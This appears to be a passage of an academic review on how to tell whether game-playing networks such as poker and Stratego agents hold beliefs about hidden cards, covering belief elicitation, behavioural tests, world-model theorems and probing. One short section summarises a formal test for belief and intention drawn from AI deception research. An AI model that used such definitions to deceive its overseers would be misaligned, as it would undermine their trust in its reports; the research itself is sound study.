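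Economists have found ways to limit the problem in experiments on people. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, paid participants for their play in one randomly chosen round and for their report in another. They rewarded accurate reports with lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that people who dislike risk would still do best by reporting truthfully. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, limited each participant's payments for predictions to $6 in total, compared with average earnings of about $15. They worried that larger payments might lead opponents who met repeatedly to play predictably.

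A network trained with large rewards for prediction could develop a similar fault. In equilibrium, an opponent who folds to a bet from a Jack must hold the Queen. If the network reported its prediction after the opponent responded, it might therefore bet a Jack just to see whether the opponent folded, without bluffing or being mistaken about the hand.

### Do people act on the probabilities they state?

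Even an honest report helps only if it matches the estimate that causes the action. People are the best-studied case, and their reports match imperfectly. In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 students played a game 60 times against a fixed opponent, choosing Green or Red each round. Before each round, they wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each colour. Their own choices were the best response to those probabilities about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Assuming instead that players respond to the opponent's average past behaviour predicted about 55% of their choices.

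The students' stated probabilities predicted their own play fairly well, but predicted the opponent's play slightly less well than the opponent's past average did. The students earned an average of $4.26 from their predictions, and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the opponent's past average. Nyarko and Schotter consider whether people might choose an action in some other way and then state beliefs that justify it. The students wrote down their probabilities before playing, but they may already have decided what to play.

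People's actions matched their stated beliefs less well in harder games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three actions per player. Participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two-thirds expected from random choice. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions, as if they understood the game differently when predicting than when playing.

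Wolff and Folli list seven earlier studies, with best-response rates ranging from 52% to 89%. They suggest that people sample a probability from a range each time they need one, rather than holding a single probability in mind. In one of their experiments, participants asked for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, often gave different answers. On this account, someone can act on a belief and still contradict it a moment later. A frozen network doesn't drift this way, but its reports and actions could still draw on different internal estimates.

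Asking for beliefs can also change how people play. *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* describes a repeated game in which reporting beliefs under a scoring rule changed the early play of people with strongly asymmetric payoffs. Beliefs calculated from opponents' past actions also predicted people's choices better than the beliefs they stated.

### Acting as if one had seen the card

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a test for belief that needs neither odds nor reports. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* restates it, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

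The paper illustrates this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. A second agent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. In equilibrium the signaller defends even when it is weak, and the second agent doesn't attack. The second agent also wouldn't attack if it could see that the signaller was strong, but would if it could see that it was weak. It therefore counts as believing that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

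Because both types defend, the second agent's posterior probability that the signaller is strong is still only 0.9, but the test simply counts the agent as believing it. This can produce odd results in poker. A first player who bets with a Jack acts as it would if it could see that the opponent held a Queen, since betting would then be worth 0 chips on average and checking −1. If it saw a King, it would check. By this test, a bluffer believes that the opponent has the Queen, even if it puts the probability at exactly one half.

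A better way to separate bluffs from mistakes is to tell the network that its hand is behind, without showing it the opponent's cards. A bluffer with an accurate estimate should keep betting, because it has learned nothing new, while a player that overrated its hand should stop unless it decides to bluff instead. DeepNash's input could carry this kind of information, since it includes a table of the ranks each enemy piece could have. Experimenters could mark a hidden piece as a known 8 and compare DeepNash's moves with and without that mark. AlphaHoldem's input has no comparable place for the opponent's cards.

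The paper tests for intention in a similar way. If the second agent never attacked, whatever the signaller did, a weak signaller would go back to retreating, so it had defended in order to prevent an attack. In Stratego, one could test whether DeepNash would still chase an 8 with a Scout if the 8 was going to retreat anyway.

The table below lists what a network that has just bet a hopeless hand should do if the bet was a bluff and if it came from a mistaken belief, assuming the network registers the change.

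| Test | Bluff on an accurate estimate | Honest bet on an overrated hand | Trained response, no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces a final bet with the same hand | Folds | Calls | Folds, if training punished such calls |
| Opponent can't fold | Stops betting | Keeps betting | Keeps betting |
| Side bet on winning a showdown | Refuses | Accepts at fair odds | No consistent answer |
| Reports its chance of winning a showdown | Low | High | No consistent answer |
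| Learns that its hand is behind | Keeps betting | Stops, or starts to bluff | Keeps betting |

### Why a frozen network may fail these tests

A person who is told that the opponent must call can work out that a bluff won't succeed. A frozen poker network can take the new rule into account only if its input reflects it. If the input stays the same, the network will bet exactly as before, even if its bluffs rest on an accurate estimate, and this is easy to misread as a mistaken belief or a habit. If experimenters do change the input, they may create a combination of numbers that never occurred in training, so training won't have directly shaped the network's response to it. The network might then stop betting only because the unfamiliar input disrupts it, which is easy to misread as evidence that it had been bluffing.

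The problem remains even for an agent that reasons well. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that acts optimally according to an internal model and correctly predicts what each of its decisions will do in the training environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose success is linked to blood pressure, for patients who also take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models can agree on everything the AI saw in training and still lead to opposite choices for these patients. Under one model, the first treatment has a 20% success rate and the second 80%, while under the other the first has 80% and the second 40%.

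Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision in such a case. Ruling one out tends to be easier when the altered circumstance was already common in training. An opponent who can never fold may be very unlike those a poker network trained against, so the network's behaviour against ordinary opponents may not be enough to predict what it would do, even if it has a detailed internal model of the game.

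### Making the tests familiar

One remedy is to look for tests that already occur in training. Final calls are the best example, because a poker network makes very many of them. Poker with three or more players also has a near equivalent of the no-fold test. When one player is all in, the others can keep betting against each other, but they can't make that player fold. If the network has no chance of beating the all-in player, and the others have not yet bet anything extra, a bluff can't win anything. A network that bluffs in ordinary positions but not in this one is responding to something relevant to whether a bluff can win.

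But training rewards the right response in familiar test positions, so a network could learn each response separately, like entries in a lookup table. Training also tends to remove errors in these positions, so passing there is weak evidence that the network's estimates are accurate in rarer ones. Natural tests are therefore better for detecting a distorted estimate than for proving that an accurate one exists.

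Experimenters could instead train a policy on many versions of the game, with the payoffs given as input, and test it on combinations withheld from training. The versions might differ in the size of the ante, the odds of a side bet, or whether the opponent may fold. A network that combined a single estimate with the given odds should switch from accepting to refusing at the right point, even for new odds. A network that had memorised separate responses would be less likely to do so. It could still get some answers right by interpolating between similar odds, so the withheld versions should differ from the training versions in their rules as well as in their stakes and odds.

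Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a related method works under strong assumptions. The method uses the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals to estimate the probability that an action has a given result. The agent must choose between two goals: that the result occurs at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or that it occurs more than *k* times. Its first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the likelier one. The experimenter raises *k* until the choice changes and estimates the probability from that point, much as one could by varying the odds of a side bet. If the true probability is 0.75 and the agent always performs optimally, the error is at most about 0.06 for goals with 101 steps.

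The method also worked in simulations where the agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. It can't recover the probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate results, and the proof covers only environments without hidden information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments with hidden information and to agents that randomise, though estimates from randomising agents are less accurate.

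This method is of limited help with mistaken beliefs. The proof assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment, so the method recovers the true probability. Richens and colleagues note that one can instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own internal model. The method then recovers that model, including its errors, but only because the experimenter has assumed that the agent has one. In either case, experimenters would be studying a network that had learned to handle many payoffs and may have developed estimates that an ordinary poker network never needed.

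Researchers can freeze the original network and train a small new output to answer side bets from its internal activity. This avoids the unfamiliar input, but the new output may learn the answers on its own. In Kuhn poker, it could learn from settled bets that a King is more likely after a bet than after a check. It would then answer correctly even if it were attached to the lookup table. Richens and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that train a separate model on a network's activations, noting that the knowledge could be in the agent, in the added model, or in the two jointly.

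### Whose cards is the estimate about?

A network without memory of earlier games has to estimate an opponent's cards by interpreting the current game's actions according to how its opponents played during training. An analyst who checks its estimates against the current opponent's habits may wrongly conclude that the estimates are distorted.

Suppose a network learned Kuhn poker against players who bet half of their Kings and a sixth of their Jacks. It then meets an opponent who bets Kings just as often but bluffs with only one Jack in eighteen. When the network holds a Queen and this opponent bets, the chance of a King is

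(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/18) = 0.9.

The network still calls a third of the time because the probability that a 
betting opponent held a King was 0.75 in training. Each call now loses 1.6 chips on average, while folding loses one. The network would also accept a side bet that won four chips against a Jack and lost one against a King. That bet earned a quarter of a chip on average against the training opponents but loses half a chip on average against this opponent.

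These are poor decisions, but they follow from an accurate estimate of how the training opponents played. To find out whether the network's estimate is distorted in that sense, experimenters should test the network against those opponents, or at least calculate the posterior from their strategies. This is harder after self-play, because the opponents were copies of the network that kept changing during training. The final copy is a natural choice, but the network's estimates may still reflect how earlier copies played.

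### Inferring beliefs from ordinary play

Inverse rational control is a method from neuroscience that infers an agent's beliefs from its actions, without adding bets or questions. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an agent acts rationally given its own model of the world, which may be wrong. For each possible combination of internal model and rewards, they calculate how a rational agent would update its beliefs and act, allowing for some random error. They then search for the combination that makes the observed actions most probable. The result describes both the agent's general assumptions and what it believed at each moment.

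Wu and colleagues tried this on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights are an unreliable sign of whether it is there. Travelling between the boxes or opening one reduces the animal's total reward. The researchers gave the animal false assumptions. For example, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.2. They then recovered its internal model and rewards from its actions and observations. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) reports similar success with simulated agents, using their neural activity as well as their behaviour.

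The method is close to what an analyst would want for a poker network, since it is meant to find distorted estimates. The analyst could fit the opponent bluffing rate that best explains the network's calls and folds with many different hands. But the method assumes rationality, so it can't establish that a network has beliefs. It would also fit an internal model to the lookup table. The simulated animals were rational by design, so that example shows that the method works when its main assumption is true.

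An analyst could check the assumption that the network acts rationally by fitting the model to some situations and using it to predict the network's choices in others. If a simple list of habits predicted those choices just as well, the fitted beliefs would add little.

Few researchers seem to have tried these tests on game-playing networks trained by reward. Začiragić and colleagues studied a network that outputs an expected value for every action, and they could have compared these values across hands. That comparison would not show whether the expected profit came from folds or from winning showdowns, but a version of the game without folding could help to separate the two. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compare language models' stated beliefs with their actions in Kuhn poker and four other games. They also trained a network by self-play, but used it only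 as an opponent.

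## Does training on reward alone make a network track hidden information?

Behavioural tests can detect an estimate of the hidden information only if the network has one. Networks like DeepNash have no built-in estimate, so any they have must come from training on reward. There is reason to expect one, because an accurate estimate helps a player win. But training rewards only results, and a network may be able to get the same results without an estimate.

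### Why an estimate would help

A sufficient statistic is a summary of what a player has seen and done that lets them act as well as the full record would. For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, the posterior over the current state is a sufficient statistic. For example, in poker against an opponent whose strategy never changes, a player who has concluded that the opponent has the King with probability 0.75 can forget the bets behind that estimate, as long as they remember the current state of the betting.

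Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compare the way a posterior changes with the way a network's memory changes. Suppose an agent gives probability *b*(*s*) to each hidden state *s*, makes a move *m* and then observes *o*′. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o*′ | *s*′) Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *m*) *b*(*s*).

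*T* is the probability that the move turns state *s* into *s*′, and *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. In Kuhn poker the opponent's card stays the same during the hand, so *T* has no effect, and *O* is the rate at which the opponent bets with each card. This calculation gave the 0.75 probability that a second player with the Queen faces a King after a bet.

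A recurrent network reads its observations one at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. (Researchers usually call this the hidden state, but "hidden" here only means internal.) The two updates have the same form:

*b*ₜ = *f*(*b*ₜ₋₁; *m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

*h*ₜ = *u*(*h*ₜ₋₁; *m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *f* is Bayes' rule, *h* is the network's memory, and *u* is the update the network has learned. Both *f* and *u* combine an old summary with the latest move and observation. If using *f* would earn the most reward, training could shape *u* to serve the same function. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes learned memory in general as an approximation to the posterior, limited by the network's capacity and its data.

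But the similarity between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it seems, because any step-by-step memory fits the second one, including a memory that just adds each new observation to a list. That full record is also a sufficient statistic, though a large one. Some game programs, such as AlphaHoldem, have no memory of this kind. AlphaHoldem receives the whole betting history at every decision, so it would have to work out any estimate from the beginning each time.

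### Why a policy might not need one

The classical results show that an optimal agent can be built around posteriors, which are a sufficient statistic for good play. As Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, these results don't show that every optimal agent must contain posteriors. A policy needs to tell two histories apart only if they call for different actions.

Kuhn's second player shows how little a policy may need. Suppose this player holds the Queen and the first player, who bluffs with a fraction *a* of their Jacks, checks. The probability of a King is then

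(1 − 3*a*) / (2 − 4*a*),

which falls from 0.5 when *a* is 0 to 0 when *a* is 1/3. One stored instruction covers the whole range.

When facing a bet, the second player has a closer decision, but the posterior doesn't settle it either. The posterior is 0.75 whenever *a* is above zero, which makes calling and folding equally good. The equilibrium rule of calling one time in three comes from the first player's incentives. If the second player called with a Queen more often, betting the Jack would do worse than checking it, and if the second player called less often, the first player should bet every Jack.

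The stored-strategy argument generalises this. An equilibrium strategy maps what a player has observed to action probabilities, and a player can follow it without computing a posterior, as the lookup table for Kuhn poker does. Stratego is too big for such a table, so the argument shows that a network could bluff well without computing a posterior, but not that any particular large network does so.

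Predicting the result of a game can also take more information than choosing a move. After two checks, a Queen is worth 1 − 2*p* chips on average, where *p* is the probability of a King. In the earlier example, *p* is 0.375, so the Queen is worth 0.25 chips. The policy can ignore *p* here, but an accurate value head has to output 0.25, which the formula converts back into *p*. DeepNash has a value head, so its training somewhat favors tracking the opponent's pieces even where they don't affect the move. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise observe that predicting the value of every action generally takes a richer summary than acting well.

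Still, a value head could learn 0.25 as the average result of such positions without representing any cards. When the opponent could hold more than two different cards, many probability distributions over those cards give the same expected result.

### What capable agents must contain

Some theorists have tried to prove that good enough performance requires knowledge of the environment. Richens and colleagues have a method for estimating probabilities from an agent's choices between goals, and it doubles as a proof of this kind. If the choices are enough to reconstruct how the environment behaves, the policy must contain that information. Suppose that an agent can pursue any goal of up to *n* steps, with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. The error in reconstructing a transition probability *P* is then at most

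√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Even an unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps, the limit on the model's error for an event with probability 0.01 is 0.014. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the event can happen.

This theorem does not show that a poker network estimates its opponent's cards. It covers agents that accept many different goals, while a poker network learns to pursue only one. It also concerns how the world changes rather than its current state. And Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

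Cifuentes's extension to hidden information holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the experimenter defines the goals in terms of the real states, which the agent can't see. To do as well as possible, the agent has to choose the likelier of two goals at the start, but after that it can move at random, and it may reach its goal without being able to tell. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and for that the agent needs to know how the environment generally behaves, not the current state.

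Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. Poker seems closer to this case, since players see the chips they win but often don't see the cards they beat.

Nayebi addresses the question more directly by proving that agents with low average regret on suitable prediction tasks must have "belief-like memory". Regret is the share of the achievable success that an agent misses. In each task, the agent bets on whether a future event will happen. If the event has probability 0.75, betting on it succeeds 75% of the time and betting against it succeeds 25% of the time, so an agent that bets against it with probability *w* has a regret of 2*w*/3.

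Suppose the event has probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after another, and the two histories are equally common. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way each time. It is wrong half the time on average, and its regret is 1/3. An agent with much lower regret must have different memories after the two histories.

These tasks resemble side bets on a hidden card, which ordinary poker networks never make. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this type can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. Poker does test some distinctions, for instance when a final call is right after one betting history and wrong after another. But the agent only has to distinguish the two histories. AlphaHoldem's input does this automatically, and so does a lookup table with an entry for each history. The theorem is therefore compatible with a stored strategy.

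### Looking inside networks that play games

Since theory leaves both possibilities open, researchers have to look inside trained networks. DeepMind researchers did this early on in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams in the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent received only game points and its own view of the game, and the map was different in every game. The agents learned from internal rewards based on the points, and the training procedure adjusted these rewards to increase wins.

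To find out what the agents represented, the researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". For each fact, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the answer from the agent's internal state. If the classifier was accurate, they said the agent had "knowledge" of the fact. A small separate model like this is now usually called a probe, and a fact is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations better than a stated baseline.

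For one of the facts, whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the classifier scored 91% AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The same test on an agent trained by self-play scored 70%. This compares two agents but doesn't show how much a classifier could have read directly from the screen.

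Jaderberg and colleagues also tracked when each fact became decodable during training. Facts about the agent's own base came first, followed by those about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later those about the teammate's situation. Information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many units after 45,000 games, but by about 200,000 it was concentrated in a single unit that was active only when the teammate had the flag. Because nobody had trained the agents to represent any of these facts, this is good evidence that reward can produce decodable information, but it doesn't show that the agents' actions depended on that information.

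In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. They then fitted classifiers to an agent's memory and, for comparison, to its raw observations from five consecutive time steps. If a fact is just as easy to read from the observations, finding it in the memory is only weak evidence that the network inferred it.

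Most facts, including whether the agent or its teammate was closest to the ball, were easier to read from the agent's memory than from its observations. Whether the agent was on the ground was equally easy to read from both, and whether its teammate had fallen over was harder to read from the memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that the teammate's fall may matter less to the agent's behaviour, as one would expect if a policy mainly needs information that changes its actions.

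These players didn't learn from reward alone, because they first imitated recordings of human movement and practised football drills. They also had little to infer, since their observations determined the ball's exact position and included the positions of the other players' hands, feet and pelvises. The study is more about how a network reorganises visible information than about how it infers hidden facts.

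Liu and colleagues measured what the players' behaviour depended on by moving one object at a time and recording how much the action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 700 times as much effect as moving an opponent, but by the end it had less than 10 times as much. The opponents' positions were visible from the start, but the policy began to depend on them strongly only after the players had learned to run and control the ball.

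### Comparing a network's memory with the posterior

Capture the flag is too complicated to calculate the correct posterior, so Lambrechts and colleagues chose simpler problems in which they could calculate it or approximate it closely. In the T-Maze, an agent finds out at the start whether a treasure is up or down, walks along a corridor 50 or 100 steps long, and has to turn toward the treasure at the end. In the Mountain Hike, an agent heads for a summit with only noisy readings of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

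The researchers trained five types of recurrent network to predict the value of each action. They then estimated the mutual information between each network's memory and the posterior, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the shorter maze, an agent that plays well is equally often in each of 102 situations, and the correct posterior always identifies the right one. A network's memory can therefore have at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about the posterior. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

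Information and reward also rose together in the other problems, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.82 in the shorter maze. One of these problems was a maze where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, so even a perfect reasoner would be unsure of its position.

High mutual information doesn't prove that a network computed anything like a posterior. The history completely determines the posterior, so a memory that stored the full history would have as much information about the posterior as possible. In another experiment, the researchers added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the memory's information about these irrelevant variables fell while its information about the relevant ones rose. This counts against the idea that the network just stored the history,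 because it would then have kept information about both.

The network still kept some irrelevant information. With four extra variables in the maze, its memory contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. On the whole, these results favour a position between the two arguments. Training on reward produced information about the posterior, but mainly about the parts that affected the reward.

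Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made a more detailed comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on families of tasks whose settings changed in every episode, so the networks had to work out the current settings as they went. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In the simplest bandit, an ideal Bayesian player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

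The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal players. Mikulik and colleagues then learned translations from each network's memory to the ideal player's and back, and checked whether the translated memories still led to the right outputs. Translating from the network to the ideal player worked well, but translating back was less accurate. The researchers think this is because the networks keep unnecessary distinctions. For example, a network predicting coin tosses may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while an ideal predictor is in the same state after both.

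The networks learned from reward only in the bandit tasks, since the other tasks trained them directly to predict. Comparing memories is also least informative in the bandit tasks, where untrained networks' memories often matched the ideal player's about as well as trained networks' did. This is probably because a large random network gives nearly every history a distinct memory, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The posterior that researchers decode from a network trained on reward may therefore not result from the training, unless the same method does worse on an untrained copy.

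### When reward and memory come apart

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, designed tasks to measure success and memory separately. Each task is a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even.

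Because the rules are known, one can calculate the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the end. With *r* steps left in state *q*, it is

*V*(*q*, *r*) = ½ maxₓ *V*(next(*q*, *x*), *r* − 1) + ½ meanₓ *V*(next(*q*, *x*), *r* − 1),

where next(*q*, *x*) is the state that follows *q* after symbol *x*. In the parity task, a perfect player who gets to choose the last symbol always wins, and otherwise has an even chance, which makes 75% overall. Random play wins half the time, so its score is 0.67 of the best achievable. To do better, an agent has to know whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

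Allchin then used a probe to check whether the network's activations contained the state. To test whether this type of network could track the state at all, Allchin also trained one directly to name it. That network was right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a network trained on reward failed to represent the state, its architecture was not the cause.

The training method made a large difference. On the parity task, networks trained with a weak learning algorithm did no better than random play, and the probe did no better than always guessing the most common state. Five times as much training didn't help. With PPO, the score rose to about 0.8, and the probe was 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate than that guess. On another task, where the agent had to make a binary number divisible by 3, five times as much training with the weak algorithm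 raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's advantage from 2 to 34 percentage points. So when a probe finds no estimate in a network, the reason may be too little training rather than a strategy that doesn't need an estimate.

Permutation automata were much harder than the others. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so no symbol erases the effect of earlier ones. Allchin generated 153 new automata, of which 103 were permutation automata, and trained networks on them with PPO. Networks had a perception gap on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. A perception gap means that the network could have represented the state but mostly didn't, which Allchin defined as the probe making less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. If guessing was right 40% of the time, for instance, the probe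 had to reach 70% to avoid the label.

This may be because the reward comes only at the end. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before it. Unless the agent has already learned to react to later symbols, the final reward gives training almost no information about the agent's earlier actions.

Only 2 of the 106 automata with perception gaps had average scores of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. If stored strategies that ignore the state were an easy way to succeed, many more of these networks should have scored well. But Allchin chose tasks in which random play falls well short of the best, so this doesn't show that such strategies are equally rare in poker.

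The opposite failure is a planning gap, in which a probe can decode the state but the agent still plays badly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe did 62 points better than guessing, but the agent scored only 0.41.

To find out whether such networks use the state, Allchin edited their activations in a similar task where the sequence had to end in 101. Each edit moved the activations in the direction that the probe associated with another state. If the network used this information, its preferred action should change to the one the automaton's rules predict for the new state. This happened in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Three of the networks responded more to these edits than to random ones, and two did not. All five had the same design, task and reward, so these alone do not determine whether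 a decodable state affects the action.

Training a network to also predict the state made the edits more reliable. In seven such networks, the edits moved the action as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with up to 21% for random edits.

All of these experiments concern memory, not uncertainty, as Allchin acknowledges. The symbols the agent has seen completely determine the state, so an agent that tracks them correctly can be certain of it, whereas a poker player who remembers every bet still doesn't know the opponent's card.

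### What changes when there is an opponent?

In the mazes, bandits and automata, fixed rules determine how the agent's observations depend on the hidden facts. In poker, the *O* in Bayes' rule depends on the opponent's strategy, which keeps changing during self-play. So if training does push a network towards a posterior, that posterior changes as the opponent's strategy does.

The posterior over the opponent's cards is enough for a player who wants the best reply to a fixed, known opponent. To find an equilibrium strategy, a player also has to consider what the opponent could infer about the player's own cards, which is why ReBeL uses probabilities for both hands. Researchers who compared a poker network's memory only with the posterior over the opponent's cards could miss this second set of probabilities, which the network also needs to bluff well.

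Some of the findings probably carry over. A network should tend to keep information that affects its reward and lose some of the rest, as in the experiments with irrelevant variables. A poker network might therefore represent its chance of winning but not the opponent's exact cards. Delayed rewards should also be a bigger problem in Stratego, where a game can last hundreds of moves, than in a single hand of poker. DeepNash avoids part of this problem because its input already lists what each enemy piece could still be.

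Capture the flag and humanoid football are closer to poker in that they have opponents, but the facts researchers decoded in those games were mostly about flags, bases and the players' positions. An agent can learn many of these by looking around and remembering what it saw. In poker, an opponent's cards stay hidden until the showdown, and the only evidence about them during the hand is what the opponent chooses to do.

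## How are an opponent's hidden cards read out of a network?

A poker network doesn't receive its opponent's cards as input during a hand, but the researchers who run the game can see them. They can train a probe to predict those cards from the network's activations, then check its predictions against the actual cards. Interpreting a good score is harder than training the probe, because a probe can also score well by ruling out cards that are visible elsewhere or by using facts that the network merely copied from its input.

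### The procedure

1. Let the frozen network play several thousand games. At each of its decisions, save the activations of one layer along with the cards the opponent really holds.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the games for testing.
3. Fit the probe to the remaining games.
4. Have the probe predict the opponent's cards in the test games, and score the predictions.

The training and test sets should be split by game rather than by decision, because a player's hand changes little from one decision to the next. If the two sets shared games, the probe could identify the game and output the hand memorised from training.

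A linear probe gives each card *c* the probability

σ(*w*꜀ · *h* + *b*꜀),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w*꜀ and *b*꜀ are numbers fitted for that card, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. It can only weigh the activations and add them up. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which can combine activations in more complicated ways.

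One way to read out a hand is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each of the 52 cards. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) describes a network that does this to predict a bridge partner's cards from the bidding. The predictions needn't add up to 13 cards, but the paper argues that accuracy matters more than producing a valid hand.

### Scoring the predictions

AUC measures how often the probe ranks a card the opponent holds above one they don't. Top-*k* recall is the share of the opponent's cards that are among the probe's *k* highest-ranked cards. If the opponent has 13 cards and six of them are in the probe's top 13, the top-13 recall is 46%.

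Both scores depend only on the order in which the probe ranks the cards. A probe that always gives the more likely card a probability of 0.9 can score as well as one that correctly gives it 0.6. Log loss also depends on the probabilities themselves. It is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the true answer, averaged over the test set. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.75 gives 0.415 bits, and 0.25 gives 2 bits, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Log loss is the most relevant of the three scores because a bluff can be profitable at one probability of a fold and unprofitable at a slightly lower one.

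Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that log loss also gives a minimum for how much information the activations contain. If there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a card and a probe's log loss is 0.95 bits, the activations carry at least 0.05 bits of information about the card. They may carry more that a better probe might find.

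### Card counting and the raw input

A probe should first do better than the card-counting baseline, which already scores well above chance in most card games because the opponent can't hold any card the player sees in their own hand or among the discards. Only the part of the score above the baseline can come from how the opponent has played. Designers of programs for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, make the same distinction. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts from a "V0 belief" based on the remaining cards and the hints about each card, and a separate Bayesian belief also includes what the partner's actions imply.

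But the opponent's past actions are also in the network's input. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on an input can add information about a hidden fact. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model, and conclude that its activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Likewise, a poker network's activations can't contain more information about the opponent's cards than the betting history and the visible cards do.

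A network can make the information easier to read. Researchers can check whether it does by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated footballers.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probes trained on a language model's activations with predictors trained on its raw input, using models prompted to play simple repeated games. The raw input predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the activations did, since that strategy is close to an average of the opponent's past moves. The opponent's type and the game's equilibrium are more complicated functions of the input, and the predictor trained on the raw input did little better than chance on them. In those cases, the activation probe therefore depended on calculations by the language model.

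### Random labels

A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer out of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising words and memorising their labels.

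A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, so the MLP's high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to stop networks from memorising, did not reliably raise selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe relied on the property of interest or on spurious features.

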